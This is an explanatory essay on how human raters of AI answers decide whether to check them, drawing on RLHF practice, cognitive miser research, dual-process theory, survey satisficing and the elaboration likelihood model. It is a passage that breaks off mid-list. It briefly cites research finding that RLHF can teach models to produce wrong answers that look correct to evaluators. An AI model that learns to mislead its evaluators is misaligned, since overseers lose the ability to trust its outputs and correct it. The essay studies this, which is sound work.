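# How Much Effort Evaluators Spend on Checking Answers: Cognitive Miser and Dual-Process Accounts

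## What evaluators do when an answer takes work to check

Companies that build AI systems pay many thousands of people to judge what the systems write. An evaluator is a person who judges an AI system's answer by scoring it, marking it right or wrong, or choosing between two answers. Checking an answer can take anywhere from seconds to days, and an evaluator can almost always submit a verdict without checking. Psychologists studied much the same choice about whether to check long before chatbots existed, mainly in people reading persuasive messages. According to the cognitive miser account, people avoid mental effort where they can. Psychologists use dual-process accounts to distinguish quick judgement by surface features from slower judgement by content, and to try to predict which a person will use.

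### The job, and where the verdicts go

In September 2026 the news site 404 Media described how contractors judge ChatGPT's answers for OpenAI. According to Punto Informatico's *Le conversazioni con ChatGPT non sono segrete*, an Italian account of that report, the evaluator reads a user's prompt, from which software has tried to strip personal details, and writes one sentence on what the user wanted. She then compares four answers, notes at least three points on which they meet or fall short of the behaviour OpenAI expects, scores each answer from 1 (unacceptable) to 7 (hard to improve) and explains her choice in writing. She is expected to pay extra attention to medical, legal and financial answers without sources. International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, which also draws on 404 Media, reports that some OpenAI projects can involve more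 than 10,000 contractors.

Many rating tasks are simpler. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes layouts in which the evaluator either compares two answers to one prompt, on a scale from a strong preference for A to a strong preference for B, or gives a single answer a thumbs up or down. Developers have commonly reduced even eight-step ratings to a win or loss before training on them.

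Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such verdicts to train language models. Developers start with a language model that can follow instructions. They collect people's choices between pairs of answers and use them to fit a reward model, a program that takes in a prompt and an answer and outputs a number predicting how well people would like the answer. Then they adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher numbers. The usual reward model uses the Bradley-Terry formula, in which the predicted chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>)</sup>), where *r*<sub>A</sub> and *r*<sub>B</sub> are the answers' scores. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two points 88%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting the scores until these chances match the recorded choices as closely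 as possible. The formula has no term for correctness, and as Lambert points out, the winning answer in a pair is often not correct, only better than its rival. So if evaluators went by a confident tone, the reward model learns to predict that preference.

RLHF is now one of several training stages. Where a program can check answers automatically, such as a sum with a known result, developers also train models directly on the outcome of the check. People, or AI models standing in for them, still judge much of the rest. Developers don't use every human verdict in training. According to Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*, Google told the Guardian that its evaluators' feedback helps measure how well its systems work and does not directly affect its models. If so, a careless verdict distorts a measurement, which is a smaller harm than distorting training, though a company may still use that measurement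 to choose between two systems.

### What a check costs

Verification means testing an answer against something outside it, such as a source, a calculation or the result of running the code. The time, effort and skill needed for a sufficient check vary greatly between answers that look equally finished.

Some answers, such as the name of a capital city, take little effort to check because the evaluator knows the fact or can look it up. The people who labelled short factual claims for *MUCH* (2025), a test set for AI errors, got through about 350 an hour, or one every ten seconds. But even when checking is easy, a verdict does not show whether the evaluator checked. A statistical survey that shares its main title with Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), includes two real answers to a question about who the president of South Africa is. One model gave only the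 name Jacob Zuma. The other named Cyril Ramaphosa, who had held the office since 2018, and added that politics changes and that the user should consult recent sources. The evaluator preferred the second answer, but it was longer and more cautious as well as correct, so we cannot tell from the choice alone which of these qualities led to it.

Checking a 40-line program that turns exam marks into grades requires someone who can read the programming language and will run the program on several inputs, including awkward ones. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) examined how students with Python experience judged programs of this general kind. In a pilot, the students wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The benchmark that supplied the problems determines correctness with about 34 tests per problem, written by people with no time limit.

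Checking a summary with twelve citations takes patience rather than rare skill. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), online participants researched single sentences from a chatbot's answers and judged whether they were accurate. They averaged 25.2 sentences an hour, a pace at which twelve cited claims would take 29 minutes. In a later round, when they were more practised and some had AI help, they averaged 13 an hour, which would put the summary at 55 minutes. Participants without help judged 75.1% of sentences correctly in the early round and 82.7% in the later one. If their errors were independent, the chance of judging all twelve claims correctly would be about 3% at the lower figure and 10% at the higher. These estimates are rough, since a citation saves the evaluator a search but may send her to a forty-page paper. They still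 suggest that a working evaluator's schedule can be tight. In a Guardian report reproduced by Casilli (2025) in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*, one evaluator of Google's Gemini models says her time per task was cut from 30 minutes to 15, in which she had to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words. In 15 minutes, the study's participants would have checked about six sentences at their faster pace and three at their slower one.

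Almost no evaluator can check a research-level proof, whatever they are paid. *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs* (2026) describes how mathematicians used GPT-5.4 Pro to build and certify a counterexample concerning AdaBoost, a standard machine-learning algorithm. The model ran for twelve and a half hours on verification requests alone, and people then had to judge its output. The mathematicians concluded that such collaboration mostly shifts human effort from producing arguments to verifying them, and that verification requires its own expertise.

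Researchers who need verdicts they can trust do put in this effort. For *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark built from recordings of AI agents operating computers, three evaluators judged each recording independently, and experienced reviewers settled disagreements. The evaluators had to write out their reasons, partly to discourage snap judgements. The whole effort took roughly 800 hours. Ordinary rating work has fewer resources, and answers keep getting cheaper to produce. In *VEX-Bench* (2026), a study of AI-written misinformation, the cheapest models wrote an article for about a tenth of a cent, while fact-checking it cost over 20 cents. The checker was also an AI agent, so the ratio doesn't reflect wages, but using a human checker would be unlikely to narrow the gap.

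### Reading an answer and testing it

Scrutiny is careful thought about the content of an answer, and an evaluator can scrutinise an answer at length without verifying any of it. In the earlier grading example, suppose the question asks for marks to the nearest whole number, with halves rounded up, and the program rounds each mark with Python's built-in `round` function. The code is tidy, the comments match the request, and a careful reader may follow it line by line and find nothing wrong. When run, the program returns 64 for a mark of 63.5, as required, but 62 for a mark of 62.5, because `round` takes halves to the nearest even number.

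The program therefore reads well, and testing exposes the fault only if the evaluator picks the right test. An evaluator who already knows Python's rule needs no test. Scrutiny draws on what the evaluator already knows, while verification brings in facts from outside, though a limited verification can miss the fact that matters. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) argues that readers cannot establish that a scientific text is reliable by inspecting its surface, because plausibility is exactly what a text generator produces. That seems right, but scrutiny can go beyond the surface and find a contradiction or a missing step. It cannot detect a wrong figure that agrees with everything else on the page. Fetching outside evidence also accounts for much of the cost of checking. In *VEX-Bench*, web searches made up about two-thirds of that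 cost.

The evaluator of the grading program can therefore do one of four things, or some mixture of them:

- **Approve on cues.** A cue is a feature that she can judge cheaply and that stands in for correctness, such as fluent comments, a confident tone or, in a summary, the number of references. (Cues can also make her reject a clumsy answer that is right.)
- **Scrutinise.** She reads the code and thinks about whether it does what the question asked.
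- **Verify.** She runs it on marks whose grades she knows.
- **Solve the task afresh.** She writes her own program, or works out some grades by hand, and compares.

The effort usually rises down the list, though not always. For a short multiplication, redoing it is the quickest check. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, observe that for a question about a passage of text, working through an AI's explanation can take about as much effort as answering the question oneself. An evaluator then saves little effort by checking the explanation instead of answering the question, and may do neither.

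Employers can also limit how evaluators handle answers that are hard to check. In December 2024, Google told contractors working on Gemini to stop skipping prompts outside their expertise and instead rate the parts they understood and add a note about the rest, according to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*. Google replied that its evaluators judge style and format as well as content. That is fair, but a rating of an answer's format can end up as the same number as a rating of its medical content. In Bianet's *Humans in the machine*, a contractor on another laboratory's project said the client slashed the time for each task and withheld pay for work that ran over. Some evaluators don't try to choose the best answer. One anonymous contractor quoted in International Business Times admitted to choosing answers at random or picking the worst on purpose.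 This is one person's account, and nobody knows how common the practice is.

### Counting the wrong answers that get through

Suppose an evaluator judges 100 answers, 30 of which are wrong, and she approves 12 of the wrong ones. Her false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that she approves, is 12 divided by 30, or 40%.

The false positive rate is useful because it leaves out the 70 correct answers. Suppose she approves 63 of them. She has then judged 81 of the 100 answers correctly, which sounds respectable, but 12 of the 75 answers she approved (16%) are wrong. A colleague who approves all 100 without reading them has an accuracy of 70% and a false positive rate of 100%. When most answers are right, a careless evaluator can still score well on accuracy. But an evaluator who rejects everything has a false positive rate of zero, so the number of correct answers she rejected matters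 too.

To compute the false positive rate, a researcher needs a more reliable source than the evaluator for whether each answer is right. Wen and colleagues relied on the long test lists and on reading questions that several people had answered without a time limit. They used the rate to test whether RLHF makes a model's wrong answers harder to catch. When an evaluator only chooses between two answers, she doesn't approve either one, so there is no false positive rate in the strict sense. The nearest equivalent is how often she prefers the wrong answer when exactly one of the two is right.

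### Rating studies and advice studies

Two kinds of experiment are relevant here. In a rating study, people judge an answer they are given, as the students did with the programs and the DeepMind participants did with the sentences. In an advice study, people give their own answer and may use an AI's suggestion. Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five advice studies with 731 participants, who had to find the exit of a maze while a simulated AI proposed one. The main error of interest in advice studies is overreliance, which means accepting an AI's suggestion when it is wrong. Overreliance is similar enough to a false positive that people often use results from one kind of study as evidence about the other.

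Findings from advice studies apply only partly to evaluators. A maze participant has to name an exit, so accepting the suggestion saves her from solving the maze, while an evaluator never had to write the program, so approving it saves her only the effort of checking. The participant also answers for her own result, whereas an evaluator's mistake affects someone else, months later, and often nobody around her knows the right answer or could tell her what she missed. However, her instructions may lead her to check more, because a person whose job is to find fault has a reason for suspicion that a person looking for help lacks. It is hard to say in general which of these differences matters more. Advice studies are probably a better guide to how people respond when checking gets easier or harder than to how much checking an evaluator ordinarily does.

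Some studies mix the two designs. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI answers against a source document, some with the help of an AI-written explanation. The explanation made them faster but worse at spotting wrong answers. A search tool that pulled up relevant passages also saved time, and on simple checks it didn't make people worse at spotting errors. Jain and colleagues saw a similar pattern with an AI assistant. Its search results and evidence helped, but its judgements, shown together with its reasoning or its confidence, led people to accept its mistakes. An evaluator whose assistant gives judgements has a second AI answer to check.

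There is less evidence from outside the laboratory. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. About three-quarters of those who answered a question on checking said that they check AI output at least some of the time, for example against other online sources. "Some of the time" could mean every second answer or one in fifty, and people may overestimate how careful they were. Paid evaluators can often use the same search engines, and sometimes they have a button that runs the code. What determines how much of this checking they do?

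## The cognitive miser: the claim that people avoid mental effort

The simplest answer is that people are "cognitive misers", as the social psychologist Shelley Taylor put it in 1981. She and Susan Fiske described people this way in their textbook *Social Cognition* (1984), writing that they are "limited in their capacity to process information, so they take shortcuts whenever they can". Later writers have used the phrase for at least three different claims, and each leads to different advice for anyone who wants evaluators to check more.

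### Limited capacity, dislike of effort and selective effort

One claim is that people can keep only a few things in mind at once, so they have to simplify when a task demands more. Another is that people would rather not think hard, even when they easily could. A third is that people think hard about some things and little about others, depending on what they want and what is at stake.

How to help the evaluator check the summary's twelve citations depends on what limits her checking. If the limit is her mental capacity, her employer could split the summary into single claims, and a bonus would do little. If she dislikes the effort, a bonus or a quicker search tool might help. If she saves her effort for work that seems to need it, she needs a reason to think this summary does.

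The 1984 sentence gives limited capacity as the reason for shortcuts. Its last three words go beyond that reason, since limited capacity explains shortcuts only when a task comes near the limit. Fiske and Taylor (2020), in *Social Cognition evolves*, recall that early researchers deliberately left motivation out to see how much they could explain without it. Dislike of effort is a motive, so strictly speaking it was never part of the original model, even though the word "miser" suggests it.

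Early research found that people are selective about where they spend effort. For her 1980 dissertation, Fiske showed participants photographs of 16 people whose conduct ranged from friendly to unfriendly and from responsible to irresponsible. Participants looked longer at bad or extreme conduct and gave it more weight in their impressions. Fiske and Taylor explain that we assume a stranger is moderately nice and capable, and save our effort for people who don't fit that assumption. An evaluator who has seen hundreds of decent answers may well skim the next ordinary-looking one for the same reason. Skimming is sensible as long as wrong answers look odd, but a fluent model's wrong answers often look ordinary.

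Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist, had described selective effort in the 1950s. He proposed that people satisfice, meaning that they set a standard for what is good enough, look through the options until one meets it, and stop. Shah and Oppenheimer (2008) contrast such shortcuts with a full decision procedure, in which a person assigns a value to every option and picks the highest. An evaluator who used the full procedure to compare four answers on six qualities would make 24 judgements, weight and add them, and compare the totals. A satisficing evaluator reads until an answer seems good enough and gives that one the top score. People in Simon's account need not dislike thinking, because search takes time and stopping early can be reasonable. They can also change their standard, as when an evaluator raises hers because she expects an audit.

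By the 1991 edition of their textbook, Fiske and Taylor had moved from the miser to the "motivated tactician", who takes shortcuts or thinks hard depending on the purpose. A year earlier, Fiske and Steven Neuberg had described the steps we follow when judging people. We first put a person in a category such as gender or age. If the category is good enough for our purpose, as it usually is with a cashier, we stop. We look more closely if the person fits the category badly or if we have a reason to care, for example because the cashier is a friend of a friend. An evaluator might likewise first categorise a response as a competent-looking medical answer and check further only if something seems wrong.

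The tactician account is more believable than the miser account but harder to refute, because someone can claim afterwards that an evaluator's goals called for whatever effort she spent. To test the account, researchers have to set or measure those goals beforehand.

### Choosing the easier deck

Psychologists assumed for decades that people avoid mental effort, but Kool, McGuire and colleagues (2010) knew of no direct test, so they designed the demand-selection task, described in *Decision Making and the Avoidance of Cognitive Demand*. In their first experiment, 43 people each drew 500 cards, choosing between two decks on a screen each time. Each card showed a coloured number. They had to decide whether the number was less than five if it was blue, or whether it was even if it was purple. The colour matched the previous card's 90% of the time in one deck but only 10% of the time in the other,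 so people who drew from the second deck kept having to switch rules. The researchers didn't mention this difference. On average, people drew from the easier deck 68% of the time, and 36 of the 43 preferred it.

The researchers ruled out several other reasons for that preference. Participants weren't trying to leave early, because they believed the session would last an hour whatever they did. They weren't just avoiding mistakes either, because the 14 people who made proportionally more mistakes on the easier deck still chose it 80% of the time. The 12 people who said they hadn't noticed any difference between the decks chose the easier one 71% of the time, so they probably weren't trying to please the experimenters. Average error rates were 1.7% on the easier deck and 2.6% on the harder one, so people were well able to do both. The preference therefore looks like a dislike of effort.

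In another of their experiments, which is closer to an evaluator's work, sixteen people judged whether completed subtractions were right or wrong. They could choose problems that needed carrying (such as 65 − 28) or ones that didn't (68 − 25). They chose the ones without carrying 73% of the time, and nobody reliably preferred the harder kind. Those who took longest over the carrying problems tended to avoid them most. That fits a dislike of effort, although Kool and colleagues point out that people who chose more of the hard problems may have become faster through practice.

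However, these participants had to answer whichever problem they picked, whereas an evaluator can often submit a verdict without checking anything. An evaluator may also care about the answer she is judging, while the participants had little reason to care whether 7 is even. The 68% figure therefore doesn't show what share of answers evaluators leave unchecked. It is also well below what "whenever they can" would imply, because participants drew from the harder deck about a third of the time.

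Later experiments mostly find that people prefer easier tasks, but they differ on how strong the preference is. In *The transdiagnostic structure of mental effort avoidance*, 811 people chose the easier option 65% of the time. Those with higher IQs avoided effort slightly more, which is evidence against the idea that people avoid hard tasks only because they are bad at them. With a different pair of tasks, 46 of 50 people in *Investigating an effort avoidance account of attentional strategy choice* preferred the easier one. But people were close to indifferent in *The roles of intrinsic motivation and capability-related factors in cognitive effort-based decision-making*, which took each person's skill into account and offered two fairly similar levels of difficulty. Some people in *The role of objective and subjective effort costs in voluntary task choice* sometimes chose the harder task,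 especially when the possible reward was larger.

The measure is also flawed because someone who draws equally from both decks may not mind the effort, or may not have noticed that the decks differ. *Is it cognitive effort you measure?* mentions some evidence that people who notice the difference avoid the harder option more. Evaluators usually know that opening twelve sources is more work than opening none, so the card experiments may understate how strongly they would avoid the extra work.

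### Putting a price on effort

Westbrook, Kester and Braver (2013), in *What Is the Subjective Cost of Cognitive Effort?*, measured people's dislike of mental effort in dollars. Participants watched letters appear one at a time and had to notice when a letter matched an earlier one. In the easiest version, the 1-back, they compared each letter with the one just before it. In the 4-back, they compared it with the letter four places earlier, which required constantly updating their memory of the last four letters.

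After practising, participants chose between repeating a harder version of the task for $2.00 and repeating the 1-back for less, starting at $1.00. The 1-back offer went up by about 50 cents if a participant turned down the dollar, and down if she took it. Each change was half the size of the one before, and after six choices the researchers had a good estimate of the offer that would leave her indifferent between the two tasks.

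For the 25 younger adults, $2.00 for the 4-back was worth the same as $0.98 for the 1-back, so on average they would give up $1.02 to avoid the harder version. For the 25 older adults, aged 63 to 88, $2.00 for the 4-back was worth only $0.40 for the 1-back. Pay depended on keeping up the effort, not on getting the letters right. People performed worse on the harder versions, but they valued the work less as it got harder even after the researchers accounted for performance.

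Participants varied widely around these averages, and some always took the easier version while others always took the harder one. People who minded the effort less tended to score higher on need for cognition, a questionnaire measure of how much someone enjoys hard thinking, but the link accounted for only about 10% of the variation between people.

If people weigh effort against reward, they can dislike mental work and still do it when the reward is large enough. Later theorists formalized this trade-off as a cost-benefit rule. On this account, a flat fee per rating is odd because the evaluator earns the same whether or not she opens the sources, so checking them takes extra effort for no extra pay.

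### Satisficing on a rating form

Survey researchers faced a similar problem, since people rarely gain anything by answering questionnaires carefully. In 1991 the psychologist Jon Krosnick applied Simon's term "satisficing" to the shortcuts respondents take. To answer a question well, a respondent has to interpret it, search her memory, combine what she finds into a judgement and match that judgement to one of the options. In weak satisficing she does all these steps carelessly. In strong satisficing she skips the memory search and the judgement, and picks an answer that will look reasonable. Typical signs of satisficing are choosing the first acceptable option, agreeing with whatever the question asserts, giving every item the same rating, and answering "don't know".

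Krosnick expected satisficing to increase with the difficulty of the task and to decrease with the respondent's ability and motivation. Leaving out constants, his formula is:

likelihood of satisficing = task difficulty / (ability × motivation)

OpenAI's contractors reportedly score four answers on a form. Suppose that for one prompt the difficulty is 12, the evaluator's ability is 3 and her motivation is 4. The ratio is then 12 / (3 × 4) = 1. If her motivation drops to 2 late in a shift, the ratio rises to 2. For a colleague with an ability of 1, the same drop raises the ratio from 3 to 6, an increase of 3 instead of 1. For a research-level proof, almost every evaluator's ability is close to zero, so the ratio is enormous however motivated the evaluator is.

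The numbers are invented, and the formula has no units. A probability cannot be 6, so the formula is best read as a description of whether each factor raises or lowers the probability, plus the claim that low ability and low motivation worsen each other's effects.

On the form, weak satisficing might mean reading the medical answer but not looking up the dose. Strong satisficing might mean giving four scores of 5, which software can easily flag, or varying the scores with the tone of the answers, which is harder for software to detect. Having to write three points makes pure guessing more laborious, but an evaluator can still write "clear, well organised, polite" without checking anything. Google's rule against skipping unfamiliar prompts also removed its contractors' way of answering "don't know", which is often the honest answer in this job.

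Some evidence supports the formula's directions. Gideon, Helppie-McFall and Hsu (2017), in *Heaping at Round Numbers on Financial Questions*, found that survey respondents rounded sums of money more often when the question was harder, when their ability was lower and when their motivation was lower. When respondents used their records, this made the task easier and reduced rounding. An evaluator who already has the right page of the source open is in a similar position. But a person who doesn't know her savings to the dollar ought to round, so rounding isn't always a shortcut.

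*Personality and Survey Satisficing* reviews several studies in which people less interested in a survey's topic gave more "don't know" answers. In another study, job applicants spent longer on a questionnaire than people who already had the job, presumably because they had more to gain. But people interested in a topic usually know more about it, so these comparisons don't separate motivation from ability very well.

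### A wrong answer that looks easy

In the cases so far, people know that a harder option exists and pass it up. The Cognitive Reflection Test covers cases where they don't notice that anything needs checking. *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* (Frederick, 2005) introduced the test, which has three short problems. In the best known, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost?

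Most people think of 10 cents. But if the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together would cost $1.20. If the ball costs *x*, the bat costs *x* + 1.00, so 2*x* + 1.00 = 1.10 and *x* is 5 cents. Checking an answer to this problem takes one addition, far less work than checking almost any AI answer.

Frederick collected results from 3,428 people, most of them American university students. A third solved none of the three problems, and 17% solved all three. The share who solved all three was 48% at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and 5% at the University of Toledo.

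His other findings are more relevant to evaluators. People who answered "10 cents" guessed that 92% of others would solve the problem, while those who answered "5 cents" guessed 62%. So the people who got it wrong thought it was easier. They seem to have seen nothing to check, rather than considering a check and deciding against it. People also did much better on a similar problem about a banana and a bagel that cost 37 cents together, with the banana costing 13 cents more than the bagel. No tempting answer comes to mind for that problem, so people work it out. A complete, fluent AI answer is more like the bat-and-ball problem, because it gives the evaluator a tempting answer.

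Daniel Kahneman and Frederick had explained such mistakes in 2002 by attribute substitution, in which a person answers an easier question in place of a hard one without noticing. By their account, this happens when the quality she has to judge is hard to assess, a related quality comes to mind easily, and she doesn't catch the substitution on reflection. In a 1973 experiment by Kahneman and Amos Tversky, some people rated how likely a student called Tom W. was to be studying each of nine subjects, while others rated how much he resembled a typical student of each. The two sets of ratings were almost identical, even though some subjects have far more students than others. The people asked about likelihood had apparently judged resemblance instead. Similarly, an evaluator asked whether a legal summary is correct may instead judge whether it sounds like a lawyer wrote it.

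Practice alone doesn't seem to correct the error. In *The non-effects of repeated exposure to the Cognitive Reflection Test*, Meyer, Zhou and Frederick (2018) studied 14,053 workers on Amazon's crowd-work site who took the test up to 25 times. Each extra attempt added 0.024 correct answers on average, so gaining one correct answer would take about 42 attempts at that rate. All the improvement came from the minority who kept spending time on the problems. Evaluators also repeat similar tasks, often without learning which verdicts were wrong.

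### Two systems, or one

Many psychologists explain how people answer the bat-and-ball problem by distinguishing two kinds of thinking, which Keith Stanovich and Richard West named System 1 and System 2. System 1 is quick and takes almost no attention. Frederick's example is recognising your maths teacher as she walks into the classroom. System 2 is slow and effortful, such as working out the square root of 19,163 without a calculator. In the most common version of the theory, System 1 produces a default answer, which System 2 either leaves unchanged or corrects. On this view, careless evaluators rely on a good first impression of an answer without using System 2 to check it.

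Gideon Keren and Yaacov Schul argued against this two-system view in *Two Is Not Always Better Than One* (2009). Theorists had listed many pairs of opposites, such as fast and slow, automatic and controlled, and unconscious and conscious, and assumed that the attributes on each side occur together. Keren and Schul argued that many of these opposites are matters of degree, and that nobody had shown that the two sets of attributes belong to separate systems.

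Jonathan Evans and Stanovich conceded part of this in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (2013). They preferred to speak of two types of processing, and defined them by one main difference. Type 2 processing requires working memory, the small store in which people hold and manipulate information, and Type 1 doesn't. Speed and the other features usually accompany this difference but don't define the types. Evans and Stanovich also rejected the idea that Type 1 processing always produces errors and Type 2 always produces correct answers.

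In *The Mythical Number Two* (2018), David Melnikoff and John Bargh disputed the division of mental processes into two types. They argued that being intentional, conscious, controllable and efficient are four separate features, which don't consistently occur together. Four features that can each be present or absent allow sixteen combinations, but a theory of two types covers only two. For instance, an experienced programmer spots a missing bracket quickly and with little effort, but only because she set out to read the code. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues, including Evans and Stanovich, replied that the theory had never required all the features to occur together.

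The reply seems fair as a defence of the 2013 definition. But that definition treats speed and awareness as only typical correlates of each type of processing, so an observer can't tell which type led to a quick verdict.

Wim De Neys has instead challenged the idea that people reach the right answer by correcting a wrong first intuition. With Sandrine Rossi and Olivier Houdé, he reported in 2013 that people who answered "10 cents" were less confident than when they answered a version of the problem with no trap in it, apparently because they sensed that something was wrong. In later experiments with Bence Bago, people first had to answer quickly while holding a pattern in memory, and could then think again. Many of those who ended up with the right answer had already given it the first time, so their deliberation hadn't corrected an error.

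In the blog post *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited* (2018), Drossbucket claims to hate effortful thought but finds the other two problems in the Cognitive Reflection Test obvious, because practice with ratios and exponential growth has trained the right intuitions. A high score can therefore come from practice as well as reflection, and a low score may partly be due to weak arithmetic.

Frederick had evidence that people correct a wrong first answer, including test papers on which people had crossed out "10 cents" and written "5 cents", but never the reverse. The two findings are compatible, because crossings-out show only who changed their minds, not who saw the right answer at once. Defenders of the default view can also point out that most people's first answer is still wrong. De Neys's results are fairly encouraging for evaluators, since a vague feeling that something is wrong could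 prompt them to check. But his participants had all learnt the arithmetic they needed, whereas an evaluator who has never studied pharmacology is unlikely to feel any doubt about a wrong dose.

### When a shortcut is good enough

Another objection is that calling people misers suggests their shortcuts serve them badly, but a low-effort judgement can be accurate if it relies on a good cue. Suppose again that 30 of 100 answers are wrong, and that an evaluator approves an answer whenever its links open and lead to pages on the right topic. If 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones pass, she approves 63 right answers and 6 wrong ones. She has then judged 87 of the 100 correctly, spending perhaps a minute on each. The unaided participants in the study by Jain and colleagues researched every sentence and were less accurate. Their task was different, so the comparison is only rough, but it shows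 that checking a good cue can be about as accurate as slower work.

But cues can become unreliable. If wrong answers start to include working links as often as right ones do, the same evaluator, with the same habits, approves 63 right answers and 27 wrong ones. She is now correct on 66 of the 100, fewer than the 70 she would get by approving everything.

How well a shortcut works also depends on who uses it. In mock elections that Richard Lau and David Redlawsk reported in 2001, shortcuts generally made political experts more likely to choose the candidate who suited them best, but made novices less likely to do so. Experts presumably have better cues, or know when to distrust them. Similarly, a senior programmer who glances at a piece of code may judge it more accurately than a beginner who reads it for ten minutes.

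Most of the miser claim doesn't depend on there being two systems. The card and letter experiments compare different amounts of the same kind of demanding work, so all their results are compatible with a single scale of effort. Krosnick's account requires only that people can do the steps of a judgement more or less thoroughly. Without two systems, attribute substitution would still describe what happens when someone answers an easier question than the one on the form, but the usual explanation, that a second system failed to intervene, would no longer apply.

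Speed would also be an unreliable sign of carelessness. An employer who flags fast evaluators will catch some who aren't reading, but also some experts who saw the mistake at once. An evaluator who takes twenty minutes may have spent most of that time finding reasons to support her first impression.

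## The elaboration likelihood model: scrutiny needs motivation and ability

An evaluator can spend twenty minutes on an answer and hardly think about whether it is right. The social psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo built a theory that separates thinking hard from thinking about the merits. They started from research on persuasion, which by the 1970s was full of conflicting results. An expert speaker sometimes persuaded more people than a non-expert, sometimes as many, and sometimes fewer. In *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, Petty and Cacioppo (1986) argued that such results make sense once we know how much the audience thought about the message.

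### Two routes and everything between them

Elaboration is the amount of thought a person gives to the merits of a message. Someone who elaborates compares the arguments with what she already knows, draws inferences and judges for herself whether they hold up. Petty and Cacioppo give the example of the US Treasury Secretary proposing a tax reform. One citizen goes to the library, consults tax lawyers and works out her own taxes under the new rules. Another supports the plan because she trusts the Secretary, or opposes it because she opposes every tax increase.

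Petty and Cacioppo call persuasion through thought about the merits the central route, and persuasion through cues the peripheral route. The two routes are the ends of a continuum from no thought to a full examination of every argument. The more people think about the arguments, the less cues matter relative to the arguments. Someone in the middle may weigh two of the arguments carefully and take the rest on trust.

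A person can think hard without taking the central route. Petty and Cacioppo describe a student who hasn't learnt the material for a multiple-choice exam. He picks "b" because "a" is seldom the right answer and "c" has come up twice. He may put effort into this, but none of it goes into the question itself. An evaluator does much the same if she spends her twenty minutes guessing which answer her reviewer would prefer.

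The theory assumes that people want to hold correct opinions but differ in how much work they are willing and able to do to form them. Petty and Cacioppo cite Taylor's description of people as cognitive misers to explain why nobody can scrutinise every message. Motivation depends on factors such as how much the topic affects the person, whether she feels responsible for the judgement, and how much she enjoys hard thinking (her need for cognition). Ability depends on her prior knowledge, how clear the message is, how often she encounters it, and whether anything distracts her.

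Petty, Stephen Harkins and Kipling Williams reported in 1980 that people put less thought into evaluating a message when they believed they shared the responsibility with others than when they believed they alone were responsible. A company that gives each answer to three evaluators may therefore get less than three times as much thought as it would from one evaluator working alone.

Elaboration can also be biased when people have a stake in the conclusion. A couple looking for their first mortgage want the best loan and don't care which bank offers it, so they will probably compare the offers fairly. Parents deciding whether their child is a delinquent may think just as hard, but they have a stake because one of the conclusions threatens them. Paid evaluators are usually more like the couple, since they seldom care which answer wins. But an evaluator who has already recorded a score is a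 little more like the parents, because changing the score would mean having to explain the change.

### One feature, several effects

One of the theory's main claims, according to Petty and Cacioppo, is that the same feature of a message can influence people in several ways. In the summary with twelve citations, the citations are a cue if the evaluator only notices that there are a lot of them. If she considers whether the cited trial supports the sentence, they are part of the argument. They can also change how much she thinks, for instance by reassuring her enough to skim, or bias her thinking, so that she reads a vague sentence charitably because the sources look respectable.

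Petty, Fleming and colleagues (2002) describe an experiment in which people trusted a speaker more, and paid less attention to whether his arguments were strong or weak, when he took a position they didn't expect from him. This happened mainly among people low in need for cognition; the others scrutinised the message either way. An AI answer that includes an unprompted mention of a weakness in its own case might have a similar effect on some evaluators, though the experiment involved human speakers.

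Whether a feature is a cue also depends on what the person is trying to judge. Petty and Cacioppo imagine a cigarette advertisement with riders in a mountain landscape above a list of twenty reasons to buy the brand. The landscape is relevant information about the brand to a teenage smoker who cares about looking tough, but just a pleasant picture to a non-smoker over fifty. Similarly, fluency is a cue when an evaluator is judging whether a dose is right, but part of what she has to judge when the form includes style. If one score covers both accuracy and style, it is hard to say afterwards that an evaluator who rewarded good prose did her job badly.

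### Using weak arguments to detect thinking

Petty and Cacioppo usually measure how much people think about a message by writing two versions that reach the same conclusion, one with strong arguments and one with weak ones. People who think about the arguments tend to agree with the strong version and notice flaws in the weak one, while those who give them little thought respond to both in about the same way. The gap in agreement between the two versions indicates how much people thought. Asking people directly can be unreliable because they may not know how hard they thought, or may exaggerate it.

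The method can also show what a feature does. Suppose that people who aren't thinking much give the strong version 5.5 out of 10 and the weak version 5. The researchers then attribute both to a famous professor. If the scores rise to 6.5 and 6, the professor's name works as a cue, because it helps both versions equally. If they move to 7.5 and 3, the name has made people think harder, which helps the strong version and hurts the weak one. (The numbers are invented.)

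An employer could test evaluators similarly by planting a correct and a faulty version of the same answer, each with and without a confident tone. If confidence raises both scores by the same amount, the evaluators are treating it as a cue. The employer couldn't learn this from the average score alone, because an evaluator who approves everything and one who checks everything can give the same average.

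### An exam next year, or in ten years

The best known use of the method is an experiment on 145 students at the University of Missouri, which Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, designed to separate the two routes. Each student sat in a cubicle and heard a recording that argued that final-year students should have to pass a comprehensive exam in their main subject before graduating. The researchers varied three things:

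- **Personal relevance.** Half the students read that the university might change its policies the next year, when it would affect them. The other half read that the changes would come in ten years.
- **Source.** Half believed that the recording was based on a report by a commission under a Princeton professor, and half that a class at a local high school had written the report.
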